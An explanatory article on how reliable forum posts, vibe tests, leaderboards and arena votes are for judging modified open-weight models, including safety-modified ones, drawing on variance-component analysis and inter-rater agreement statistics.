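# How Reliable Are Informal Community Assessments of Modified Open-Weight Models?

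## Modified open-weight models and how people judge them

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The parameters are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model continues a text. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. Once a company releases the parameters, anyone can alter the model on their own machine and publish the result. The altered version is called a modified model, and the original is its parent model. Much of this sharing happens on Hugging Face, a website that hosts millions of models, each in its own repository (a public folder of files).

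Many people choosing among modified models judge them informally, by trying a few prompts or reading what other users found. The reliability of these judgments depends on what people are judging and how they reach their conclusions.

### Kinds of modification

Hugging Face sorts modified models into four kinds. A finetune is a model trained further on new examples, such as legal writing or role-play, which changes its parameters. An adapter is a small file of extra parameters that users load alongside the parent model, whose own parameters stay the same. A merge combines the parameters of two or more models into one. A quantized model stores its parameters at lower numerical precision, which saves memory but makes most of them slightly inaccurate. Eight billion parameters take about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

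*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face downloads, found that fine-tuned models made up 21 percent of downloads, models with continued pretraining (more training of the kind that built the parent) 16 percent, and quantized models 4 percent. People also stack these modifications, and 7 percent of downloads went to models that had been modified at least twice. A user may therefore download a compressed copy of a merge of two finetunes, made by several people working separately.

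Any of these kinds can also be a safety-modified model, meaning one whose refusals or other safety behavior someone deliberately weakened or strengthened. Developers usually train a model to decline some requests, and a school, for example, might well want one that declines more. However, the public counts cover only models with weakened safety behavior. Uploaders advertise these models with labels like "uncensored" and "abliterated".

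Estimates of the number of modified models depend heavily on the counting method. The most recent and crudest count comes from *IA sans censure (abliterated)* (Guézennec, 2026), a guide by a French freelance web developer, which found 8,159 models on Hugging Face with the word "abliterated" on September 23, 2026. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gave more than 6,500 for July, using three labels. The best-documented count, in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), is older and higher. Researchers searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, added everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published, and used the language model GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates. After 30 percent were discarded as false hits, 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026 remained: 3,471 original safety-modified models, 8,164 compressed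 copies of such models, 547 merges and 178 datasets. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The later, smaller counts don't show a decline, because they rest on a few labels and the larger one on a broad search. An earlier study, Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), examined 8,608 repositories.

In the 10a Labs count, uploaders produced about 89 original modified models a month until automated tools arrived in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards, which is a lot for anyone to test carefully. Two thirds of the repositories are compressed copies, mostly made by people other than those who modified the models, and three accounts made 52 percent of the copies. When a forum user complains that a model "got dumber", the cause could be the change to its refusals or the compression that someone else applied later.

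### From a question to a verdict

Suppose a user downloads a safety-modified model and asks it which household cleaners they should never mix. The question is sensible, but an overcautious parent model might refuse to answer because a good answer names dangerous combinations.

Before a model receives a user's prompt, a chat template converts the conversation into a sequence of tokens, which are numbered fragments of words. The template adds special tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the answer should start. Sometimes it also adds a standing instruction that the user never sees. Each family of models is trained on one such format and works best with it.

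The software then combines the parameters with the token sequence to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher score means the token is more likely to come next. Because a quantized copy's parameters are slightly wrong, it produces slightly different scores.

Then the software draws one token at random, weighted by those scores. This is sampling, and a few sampling settings govern it. The main one is temperature, written T. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

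$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

so that a low temperature favors the leading tokens and a high one spreads the chances out. Say that only two first words are in play: "Never", which opens a proper answer, with a score of 2, and "Sorry", which opens a refusal, with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1 the refusal has a 27 percent chance. At 0.5 it has 12 percent. A second common setting, top-p, keeps only the likeliest tokens, as many as it takes for their probabilities to add up to p; with temperature at 1 and top-p at 0.7, "Never" alone clears the bar and the refusal cannot happen. The same model, given the same question, would begin to refuse about one time in four, one time in eight or not at all, depending on settings that the user may never have opened.

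The software appends the chosen token and repeats the computation until it draws a token that ends the answer. The user sees one of a great many answers that the same setup could have given.

The last factor is the rater, the person or judge model that gives a verdict on the answer. Our user finds the answer clear, likes that it doesn't lecture, and posts "great model, no preaching". If the post contains nothing else, readers cannot tell whether the praise came from the prompt, the template, the parameters, the sampling, luck or the rater's taste. Users who reach a model through an endpoint, a copy that a provider runs online, know even less, because the provider picks the template and the precision.

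### Forms of informal assessment

Forum posts are the most visible form of community assessment, but many don't judge a model's quality. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 662 discussion threads about 38 much-discussed models on Hugging Face. Of the 781 topics logged, 397 concerned usability (getting access, installing the model and understanding the documentation). Comparisons with other models or on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a fixed way of scoring) came up 29 times. In the 331 threads on text models, output quality came up 7 times and general impressions another 30. Most modified models probably get less discussion than this, since only 60 of the 1,280 popular models first considered had at least 50 threads. The researchers also left out R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that the company Perplexity had retrained to answer politically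 censored questions, because political argument dominated its threads. Such argument can make it hard to learn from a forum how well a safety-modified model works.

In a side-by-side trial, a user gives two models the same prompt and reads the answers together. This keeps the prompt and the rater constant, but the template and sampling settings may still differ unless the user matches them.

Model cards, the descriptions that uploaders attach to their models, come from an interested party. Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* describes them as giving the author's perspective, and Hugging Face does not require an uploader to write one. Some cards contain numbers. Stokel-Walker quotes an uploader whose version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 refuses 7.5 percent of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. 10a Labs cites a refusal rate of 2.2 percent from Venice.ai, a company that sells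 access to uncensored models, for a model that Venice.ai commissioned. A reader can't rank the two models by these figures without knowing whether both parties asked the same questions and counted the same things as refusals.

Download counts are a rough measure of use, though they look more objective. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* states the assumption behind them, which is that people use the models they download heavily. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts requests for certain files so that a model split into many files is not counted many times. But Hugging Face does not remove repeat downloads by the same user. In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, a post for the site's own data group, yjernite lists locally stored copies, virtual machines with changing addresses, and spam as further problems.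 Even a perfect count would reflect choices users made before seeing any of a model's answers.

Hobbyist leaderboards score models using tests run by one or a few enthusiasts. *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, written by the maker of a leaderboard that ranks models partly on their willingness to answer, describes prompting the models by hand and a "long overdue" switch to automatic testing. Another hobbyist's *UGI Index* combines several leaderboard scores using what its maker calls a personal rule of thumb. It adds three times the score for "uncensored general intelligence", twice the score for "natural intelligence" and the score for writing, then multiplies the total by willingness. The ranking can depend heavily on these weights. Suppose two models are equally willing, and the first scores 60, 30 and 30 while the second scores 40, 30 and 80. Before the multiplication,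 the first leads by 270 to 260. If a user who cares most about writing swaps the weights of 3 and 1, the same scores put the second model ahead by 340 to 210.

Arenas are websites where a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site then combines the votes to rank the models.

### Vibe testing

Most forum posts draw on what users call a vibe test, in which the user picks the prompts and judges the answers by personal criteria. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied the practice in *From Feelings to Metrics*, using a survey and a collection of published comparisons.

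The survey had 51 respondents, all volunteers from sites such as X and Reddit. Of these, 47 percent called themselves AI experts and another 47 percent had some other technical background. In all, 82 percent said they had vibe-tested a model. That figure probably slightly overstates how common the practice is, because people had volunteered for a survey with "vibe-testing" in its title and the definition they read included testing done unconsciously.

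Among respondents, 73 percent said they typically try tasks from their own work, 65 percent said they compare outputs from different models, and 45 percent said they give vague instructions on purpose. Only 39 percent said they typically run the same prompt again to see whether the answer holds up. About half improvise their prompts each time, and 10 percent keep a consistent set, so even the same person may judge two models, a month apart, on different questions.

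People have reason to assess models informally even when benchmarks exist, since 86 percent of those who answered had met a model that felt significantly better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested. They were asked only whether this had ever happened, though, and they still saw some value in benchmarks. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how closely scores match their impressions, half chose 5 or 6 and nobody chose 1. When asked what benchmarks fail to measure well, 61 percent picked fit with their own workflow, 41 percent style or personality, 34 percent the handling of ambiguous requests, 32 percent stability, and 27 percent trustworthiness and safety.

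Published scores draw complaints too. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) noted that model cards, papers and evaluation platforms report different results, and that leading models had nearly reached the maximum score on several popular benchmarks. InfoQ (2026), reporting on the same announcement, attributed part of the inconsistency to differences in how people set up the tests. The uploader of a modified model may also have published no scores, which leaves a vibe test as the only test available.

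The case for vibe tests is stronger for clarity and workflow fit, which 59 and 41 percent of the survey used as criteria, than for correctness, by far the most common criterion at 92 percent. Benchmarks already measure correctness with hundreds of questions, while a vibe test has a handful. A vibe test of correctness is therefore mostly a very small benchmark, though its questions are ones the user cares about. No standard test measures whether an answer suits a particular person's way of working, and trying the model is a reasonable way to find out.

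For the second part of the study, Itzhak and colleagues gathered 40 public comparison reports: 20 YouTube reviews, 10 Reddit threads and 10 blog posts or news articles. Each had to name a model, describe at least one concrete test and give a qualitative judgment. Two language models, which the researchers had chosen by vibe-testing according to a footnote, extracted the individual tests, and the researchers checked the results. The researchers picked the reports for variety, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how common any habit is. It also does not directly cover modified open-weight models, since most of the titles concern commercial systems such as GPT-5 and Claude, two name open-weight models, and none names a modified one.

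Itzhak and colleagues define vibe-testing as evaluation through interaction, in which people adapt both what they test and how they judge the output, hoping to catch practical qualities that standard benchmarks may miss. They list seven dimensions on which the tests vary, including the type of task, its difficulty and how much the prompt leaves unsaid. They list another eleven for how people judge the output, including correctness, tone and how human the model seems.

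Under this definition, two users can disagree about a model without either being mistaken. They may have asked for different things and wanted different things from the answers, and in the paper's experiment, tailoring both to a particular user could reverse which of two models won. Informal testing is still useful for a private choice, since someone who needs help with a certain kind of bug can try the model on that kind of bug. The problem arises when that person posts a verdict on a forum without describing the bug, the settings or what they wanted from the answer, and a reader with different work to do, and perhaps a different compressed copy, takes the verdict as a fact about the model.

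## What reliability means and how disagreement is divided among its sources

A forum user's verdict that a modified model is excellent is reliable to the extent that it would stay the same if the rater, prompt, run or setup were replaced by an equally acceptable one. It is valid if it measures the quality that readers think it measures. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are perfectly consistent but wrong.

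### Agreement and correctness

In the earlier example of a user asking which household cleaners not to mix, the safety-modified model might correctly warn against bleach with ammonia but wrongly add that bleach and vinegar are fine together (they release chlorine gas). Five users who don't know this praise the answer for being direct. Their verdict is reliable because a sixth user like them would probably agree, but it provides no evidence that the model answers accurately.

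Models used as judges can also score consistently without agreeing with human raters. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open-weight models score 300 answers three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97 percent of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92 percent. But their scores correlated only weakly with the average of nine human raters, at 0.28 and 0.34 (1 is a perfect match), and were about 23 and 10 points too high out of 100. The answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is far weaker than the models people discuss on forums today, so I wouldn't expect those exact correlations elsewhere.

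Adding more judges does not necessarily help, because they may share a bias. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulated three model judges and three human raters scoring 120 written requests by learners of English, and made the model judges favor longer texts. On every standard measure, the combined model scores matched the human raters about as well as the humans matched one another. But the models added 0.23 points more than the humans did for every 9.5 extra words, on a scale from 0 to 5. Because the data were simulated, they cannot show how common such biases are, but they do show that a shared bias can pass the usual checks. Similarly, forum members who all like blunt answers could mistake bluntness for accuracy.

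As with vibe tests, people can disagree about safety without anyone being mistaken. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes an exchange in which a person proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they returned. Of 104 raters in the United States, 61 called the exchange unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70 percent called it unsafe, compared with 36 percent of White raters, though these groups had only 23 and 25 members. Both answers may be valid if each rater is reporting what seems unsafe to them. If we instead treat the raters as interchangeable instruments for measuring a single property, we have to conclude that they are unreliable.

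Asking people to review their own verdicts later can help distinguish a difference in standards from a slip. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two raters who always disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, and who each stand by their answer on review. The check is limited, because the five users in the bleach example would also stand by their verdict. It works best for matters of preference, such as how often a model should refuse. A teacher and a novelist could rank the same two safety-modified models in opposite orders for years, and averaging their scores would not represent either person's preference.

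### A score as a sum of effects

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, is a way to identify the sources of disagreement. It calls each condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the prompt or the rater, a facet. Before calculating anything, the researcher has to decide which alternatives are acceptable. Kishore points out that a reworded instruction that adds a new criterion amounts to a different test. Likewise, a role-play prompt can't replace a coding prompt if the question is whether a model can code.

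Suppose several raters score several models on the same prompts. The score that rater *r* gives model *m* on prompt *p* is then

$$X_{mpr} = \mu + M_m + P_p + R_r + MP_{mp} + MR_{mr} + PR_{pr} + E_{mpr}$$

μ is the average of all scores, and M, the quantity readers want to know, is how far the model lies above or below that average. P is how easy the prompt is for models in general, and R is how generous the rater is. The two-letter terms are interactions. MP is a model's particular strength or weakness on one prompt. MR is a rater's particular liking for one model, as when someone who hates being lectured gives a safety-modified model two extra points. PR is a rater's unusual strictness about certain prompts. E, the residual, is everything left over, including the luck of which answer the software drew.

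If these effects are independent, their variances add up, and the variance of each one is its variance component. When every rater scores a model once on every prompt, the error variance of the model's average score is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = \frac{\sigma^2_P + \sigma^2_{MP}}{n_P} + \frac{\sigma^2_R + \sigma^2_{MR}}{n_R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{PR} + \sigma^2_E}{n_P\, n_R}$$

where n_P is the number of prompts and n_R the number of raters. More prompts shrink the first and last terms, but the middle one depends only on the number of raters. A harsh rater who tries a hundred prompts is harsh a hundred times. The setup works the same way. If someone runs every prompt through the wrong chat template, the template's effect is in every answer, and only trying other setups can average it out.

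In a side-by-side trial, the same people test two models on the same prompts, which cancels part of the error. A hard prompt or a harsh rater lowers both scores equally, so P, R and PR drop out of the difference between the scores, although MP and MR remain. None of the error cancels when one user posts about one model and a second user posts about another.

Reliability can be expressed as a single number, the variance between models divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. It ranges from 0, where scores reflect only error, to 1, where they reflect only differences between models.

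### One rater with many prompts, or several raters with fewer

This example uses invented variance components for scores on a ten-point scale. The two prompt terms (P and MP) add up to 2.0, the two rater terms (R and MR) to 0.5, and the remaining terms (PR and E) to 1.5. The variance between models is 0.5. The table compares three ways of collecting 100 verdicts on one model. The standard error, the square root of the error variance, is the typical size of the error in the average score.

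| Design | Error from prompts | Error from raters | Remaining error | Total | Standard error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, one rater | 0.020 | 0.500 | 0.015 | 0.535 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 20 prompts, five raters who each judge all 20 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.015 | 0.215 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| 100 prompts shared among five raters, 20 each | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.015 | 0.135 | 0.37 | 0.79 |

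Five raters who all judge the same 20 prompts give a much more reliable result than one rater who judges 100, even though they cover a fifth as many prompts. A single rater's standard error would still be 0.71 after a million prompts. Dividing 100 prompts among the five raters works best, since it averages over both raters and prompts without requiring more verdicts.

The single rater could not detect this problem. Their harshness or generosity is the same across all 100 scores, so it doesn't add to the spread. From that spread, they would calculate a standard error of 0.19, about a quarter of the true figure.

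More raters are not always better, though. If the rater terms added up to 0.1 instead of 0.5, the first two designs would be equally good, and below that the single rater with 100 prompts would be better. Choosing the best design therefore requires measuring the components first.

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) divided the variance in scores among its sources for five language models that answered questions and also judged one another's answers. They proved that adding questions does not remove the error from the choice of judge. For single scores of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, differences in the judges' overall generosity made up about 22 percent of the variance. For the average over all 80 questions with one judge, they made up about 96 percent, because the other errors had mostly averaged out. A percentage of variance therefore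 means little without knowing whether it applies to single scores or to averages.

The choice of judge also changed the ranking. Three models came first depending on the judge, and Qwen tied for first when it was the judge, although the full panel ranked it last. With five verdicts per question, a single judge picked a different winner from the panel in 51 percent of repeated samples, compared with 20 percent when judges took turns. The panel's average was the standard for comparison, so any bias that all five judges share would not show up in these results.

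### Messing's total evaluation error

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) is the most detailed application to language models. Its framework, total evaluation error, uses estimates of the variance components, including interactions, to predict how precise other designs would be. The figures below are from the version dated April 23, 2026.

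The safety test used 36 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark covering hazards such as hate speech and self-harm. Four commercial and open-weight models answered them, and 141 pairs of prompt and answer remained after Messing dropped three refusals. Three judge models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, classified every pair as safe or unsafe. Each judge repeated this eight times for every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, producing 50,760 verdicts in total at a cost of about $12.

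The interaction between item and judge was the largest component, at 43.9 percent of the variance. The judges rated answers safe at similar rates but differed on which ones were safe. Most of the disagreement came from a few borderline cases, since 94 percent of the verdicts were "safe" and the judges were unanimous on most items. The wording of the instructions accounted for about 4 percent of the variance, and temperature for less than 5 percent. Messing estimated that doubling the number of items would cut the error variance by 39 percent, while using one judge instead of three would roughly double it.

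"Prompt wording" here means the wording of the instructions to the judge. The questions that a forum user puts to a model correspond to Messing's items, so the small share for wording does not imply that users' choice of questions matters little. That share is also a lower bound for the effect of instruction wording, because a language model wrote the five versions as close paraphrases.

The 43.9 percent figure also depends heavily on the method and the judges, although disagreement over particular items was substantial in every version. With a different statistical model, which works with odds instead of probabilities, the same interaction came to 87 percent. In another check, it came to 61 percent with three leading commercial judges, 28 percent with three open-weight judges and 24 percent with the original three.

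On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, differences between questions were the largest source of variance, at 43.4 percent, while prompt wording accounted for 0.5 percent. MMLU has an answer key, so scoring it requires no judge. Messing found that using a fixed budget to add questions first, and then wordings once the questions ran out, halved the error compared with the usual single wording.

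Standard errors calculated in the usual way were too small in both tests, by 43 percent for safety and 57 percent for MMLU. In the safety test, the usual 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value 80 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for Messing's method. In a third task, which rated political ideology on a five-point scale, the usual intervals contained the true value only 49 percent of the time.

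Messing also compared model judges with nine human raters, who had decided which country each of 50 texts about state institutions favored. A single combination of judge, wording and temperature matched the human majority 76 percent of the time on average (range 66 to 84 percent). Averaging over judges and temperatures raised this to 80 percent, which was more accurate than 73 percent of the single combinations but not the best ones. The models were wrong more often on texts where their verdicts varied most, so disagreement among judges can at least help identify which answers to recheck.

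A simulation then modeled selective reporting, in which a developer tries several configurations and publishes the best score. With ten tries and one judge, the published score was on average 0.26 points too high on a five-point scale. Averaging over eight wordings reduced this inflation by only 12 percent, while using five wordings and three judges together reduced it by 46 percent. Messing relates the result to the large public Chatbot Arena, where Meta privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 and published only the best-scoring one. But the simulation used variances from the ideology task and no Arena votes, so we cannot infer from it how much Meta gained. Selective reporting would also help an uploader who tries ten settings and puts the lowest refusal rate on the model card.

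None of these percentages can be applied to forum posts. Messing's raters were language models that judged identical answers under written instructions, while forum users choose their own questions, run different compressed copies of a model and look for different things. The shares vary widely even among studies of model judges. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), a multilingual study, the choice of judge explained 8.7 percent of the variance in scores, prompting style 1.2 percent and their interaction 5.6 percent.

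### Human raters

Studies that divide human disagreement among its sources are rarer, and the closest to this subject is about chatbot safety. Homan and colleagues collected more than 100,000 ratings of 1,340 conversations from 252 people. Differences among raters and among conversations together explained about 59 percent of the variance. The researchers did not model the interaction between raters and conversations, so the other 41 percent combines chance with any tendency of particular people to object to particular conversations. That interaction was the largest component in Messing's safety test.

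Chew and colleagues analyzed data in which the same people judged the same material twice. Four raters decided whether one sentence followed from another for 500 pairs of sentences, then reviewed the labels and explanations two months later. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the sentence pairs accounted for about 80 percent of the variance they could attribute to a source, the raters for 13 percent and the occasion for 7 percent. When they instead counted a label as wrong only if the rater later rejected it, the sentence pairs accounted for almost none of the variance, and differences between raters were the largest source. The estimates for raters are rough because there were only four. But the reversal shows that the division depends on what counts as an error, and forum users seldom agree on that.

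*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared texts on which three human coders agreed with texts on which they did not. Rewording the instructions often changed language models' labels more on the disputed texts, although the pattern differed from model to model. A model's sensitivity to wording may therefore help identify contentious answers, but it can't replace measuring how much people disagree.

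No published study seems to divide the disagreement in forum verdicts on language models among raters, prompts and setups. Ordinary threads would be poor data for one, because if each user posts once, about one model, with their own prompts and their own copy, all these factors change together from post to post and no statistical method can separate their effects. A usable study would need several people to test the same models on shared prompts, swap setups, and repeat some trials.

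## Disagreement between raters and changes in one rater over time

Without such a study, the best evidence comes from research in which several people judge the same model answers. Because the prompt, settings and text are the same for everyone, any disagreement comes from the raters. The measured amount of disagreement depends partly on the statistic used.

### Agreement statistics

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of answers that two raters label the same way. It includes agreement by chance, so two people who tossed coins to decide whether each answer was a refusal would agree about half the time.

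Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Chance agreement, p_e, depends on how often each rater uses each label. If one rater calls 30 percent of answers refusals and the other 40 percent, they would agree by chance that 12 percent are refusals and 42 percent are proper answers, so p_e is 0.54. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. It suits two raters who label the same answers. For ordered ratings, such as one to five stars, a weighted kappa counts close ratings as partial agreement.

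Fleiss's kappa handles three or more raters, who can be different people for different answers as long as each answer gets the same number of verdicts. Krippendorff's alpha lets the number of verdicts vary, so it works with missing ratings, and it accepts labels, ranks or numbers. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled at random. If forum users each tried a few prompts from a shared list, alpha would be the natural choice, because most users would have skipped most prompts.

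The intraclass correlation is used for numerical scores. Like the reliability figure in the previous section, it is the share of total variance that comes from real differences between answers. One version describes a single rater and another describes the average of a panel, and the two can differ widely. Suppose the variance between answers is 1 and the variance from raters and leftover error together is 2. The single-rater figure is then 0.33. Averaging nine raters cuts the error variance to 2/9 and raises the figure to 0.82, although the individual raters are no more reliable.

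A single study can use different statistics for different groups of raters. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, reports a weighted kappa for its two experts and a single-rater intraclass correlation for members of the public. Tiwari reports an intraclass correlation of 0.996 for the whole panel of nine people who scored GPT-2's answers. The individual raters also agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs, perhaps because the failures of such a small model are easy to spot.

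### When refusals are rare

Suppose two raters read 100 responses, label each one a refusal or a proper answer, and agree on 92. The first row of the table describes a safety-modified model that rarely refuses, and the second row describes a parent model that refuses half the time.

| Refusals counted by each rater | Both say refusal | Only one says refusal | Neither says refusal | Agreement by luck | Kappa |
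|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 90 | 89% | 0.29 |
| 50 | 46 | 8 | 46 | 50% | 0.84 |

The raters disagree on eight answers in both cases. But when almost every answer is proper, two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would already agree on 89 percent of the answers, which leaves little room to do better. Under a common convention from 1977, a kappa of 0.84 is "almost perfect" and one of 0.29 is only "fair".

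The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which answers were refusals. Both raters would report a refusal rate of 6 percent, which looks like a perfect replication, but they agreed on only two of the ten answers that at least one of them called a refusal. A reader therefore learns very little about which questions the model refuses. Kappa is also sensitive to small changes in agreement here. If the raters had matched on three refusals instead of two, it would be 0.47. Messing's safety test, in which 94 percent of the verdicts were "safe", is closer to the first row than to the second.

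Some researchers use Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. AC1 would be 0.91 for the first row and 0.84 for the second, the reverse of their order under kappa, so an AC1 from one paper can't be compared with a kappa from another. An uploader who publishes a refusal rate could avoid this problem by including the counts in the middle columns, so that anyone can calculate either statistic.

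### How far people agree about model answers

People agree fairly well when they apply a written rule. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behavior in AI systems, three pairs of people each judged whether 30 model responses broke a stated rule. Paired raters agreed on 88.9 percent of the responses, with a kappa of 0.76.

Raters' agreement depends on the question they are asked, even when the material is the same. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), people rated one set of comments on several aspects of hate speech, and alpha was 0.81 for respect but 0.54 for status. The comments weren't model answers, but a question about model answers can be just as contestable. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), five people judged 30 responses for historical revisionism, and their AC1 was 0.56.

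Raters agree much more on which of two answers is better when the models differ widely in quality. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, to talk with dementia patients. Six caregivers and four other experts then compared its responses with those of other models. Three of the ten voted on each of 400 pairs, with ties allowed. Fleiss's kappa was 0.52 overall, 0.78 for comparisons with the original Qwen3.5-9B, and 0.43 for comparisons with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. The raters' written comments on the close pairs showed that some cared more about natural language and others about calming the patient.

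The 0.78 is encouraging for modified models because it comes from comparing a modified model with its parent. But the training had changed the model a great deal, and the raters were familiar with the work. Two compressed copies of the same merge are much more alike, so agreement between forum users who compare them will probably be closer to the lower figure, or below it.

Raters without expertise or a shared goal can agree barely more often than they would by chance. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) asked 288 people to choose the more persuasive argument from pairs of model-written arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each person judged 10 pairs from a pool of 50 and could not call a tie. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 56.0 percent of the time, and alpha was 0.118.

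The public could still have had a view. If two thirds of people prefer one argument in each pair, two people picked at random will agree 5/9 of the time, or about 56 percent. With almost 60 voters per pair, as in this study, the majority's choice would be quite stable, but someone who relied on a single person's verdict would get the minority view one time in three.

A small pilot in *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) produced similar numbers. Three annotators read seven emotional conversations between a person and a model, then guessed which responses that person had preferred. Pairs of annotators agreed on an average of 57.6 percent of the comparisons, with kappas from -0.02 to 0.23. On yes-or-no questions about specific behaviors, they agreed 74.6 percent of the time, with kappas from 0.38 to 0.51. Some of the disagreement may reflect the difficulty of guessing another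 person's preferences, and three annotators are too few to support firm conclusions.

People still cite an older, higher figure of 81 percent agreement between human raters, excluding ties, from the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench. That paper compared models that differed widely in quality and are now long outdated, so the figure is weak evidence of how much raters agree on close comparisons today.

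### Error, ambiguity and taste

All these statistics treat disagreement the same, whatever its cause. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) separate three causes in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Raters may interpret the question differently, make mistakes, or have to pick one label when they find more than one reasonable.

The last cause, answers that fit either label, is easy to overlook. Suppose a model explains which household cleaners are safe to mix but, for the dangerous combinations, tells the user to ask a professional. A careful rater could think it fair to label this either a refusal or not a refusal. If 20 of 100 answers are like this, two raters who hold the same view of all 100 but choose at random on those 20 will disagree on about ten, even though neither has made a mistake.

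Guerdan and colleagues therefore suggest letting raters mark every label they consider reasonable. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxic language, and the judge they chose by the usual check against human labels performed 34 percent worse than the one they chose with their own method.

Real differences in taste remain after that, and some are between demographic groups, such as the Black and White raters in the chatbot safety study by Homan and colleagues. The largest source of evidence is HUMAINE, a dataset that Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant sent every message to two unnamed models at once and, after at least three turns, picked a winner or called a tie on five questions.

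Age divided people most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, out of 28 models. The average difference was 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. The groups did not disagree about everything, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6 percent probability of ranking first overall.

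Some of this movement may be chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. The participants also chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have disagreed partly because they asked for different things and were judging different answers. Either way, the practical advice for someone choosing a model is to give more weight to reviewers with similar needs.

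The tie rates matter more for safety-modified models. Participants called a tie in 10 percent of overall verdicts but 65 percent of those on trust, ethics and safety. An ordinary conversation probably gives people little chance to see how two models differ in safety. A user who chats with a safety-modified model and reports that it "seems safe enough" may never have asked anything that would show otherwise.

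Pooling votes from people with different needs can also hide a minority's preference. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) grouped votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) by the language of the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone was the best choice for all voters together, but serving the worst-served language group as well as possible required a mix of four models.

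### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

The same person can also give a different verdict later. One of the three annotators in the AttuneBench pilot had also been the participant in one of the seven conversations. Lubrano and colleagues found that, weeks later, this person matched their own earlier answers on 60 percent of the preference comparisons and about 80 percent of the yes-or-no questions. One conversation isn't enough to estimate how consistent people generally are, but it shows that even a person's own preferences are an unreliable standard. Averaging over many people reduces random inconsistency of this kind, but it doesn't correct a shift that moves everyone's standards in the same direction.

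*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) looks for such a shift in the public log of votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two answers and can choose one, vote for a tie, or vote that "both are bad". The researchers kept only votes between models that had not changed, meaning dated company releases and open-weight models with fixed parameters. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

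For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, or about 20 points a year. This is fast, given that the average share over the whole period was 17.1 percent. The estimate combines many overlapping pairs, most of which were on the site for only a few months. A simpler check used the 14 pairs with at least 50 votes both in May to October 2023 and in February to August 2024. The share rose in all 14 pairs, and from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

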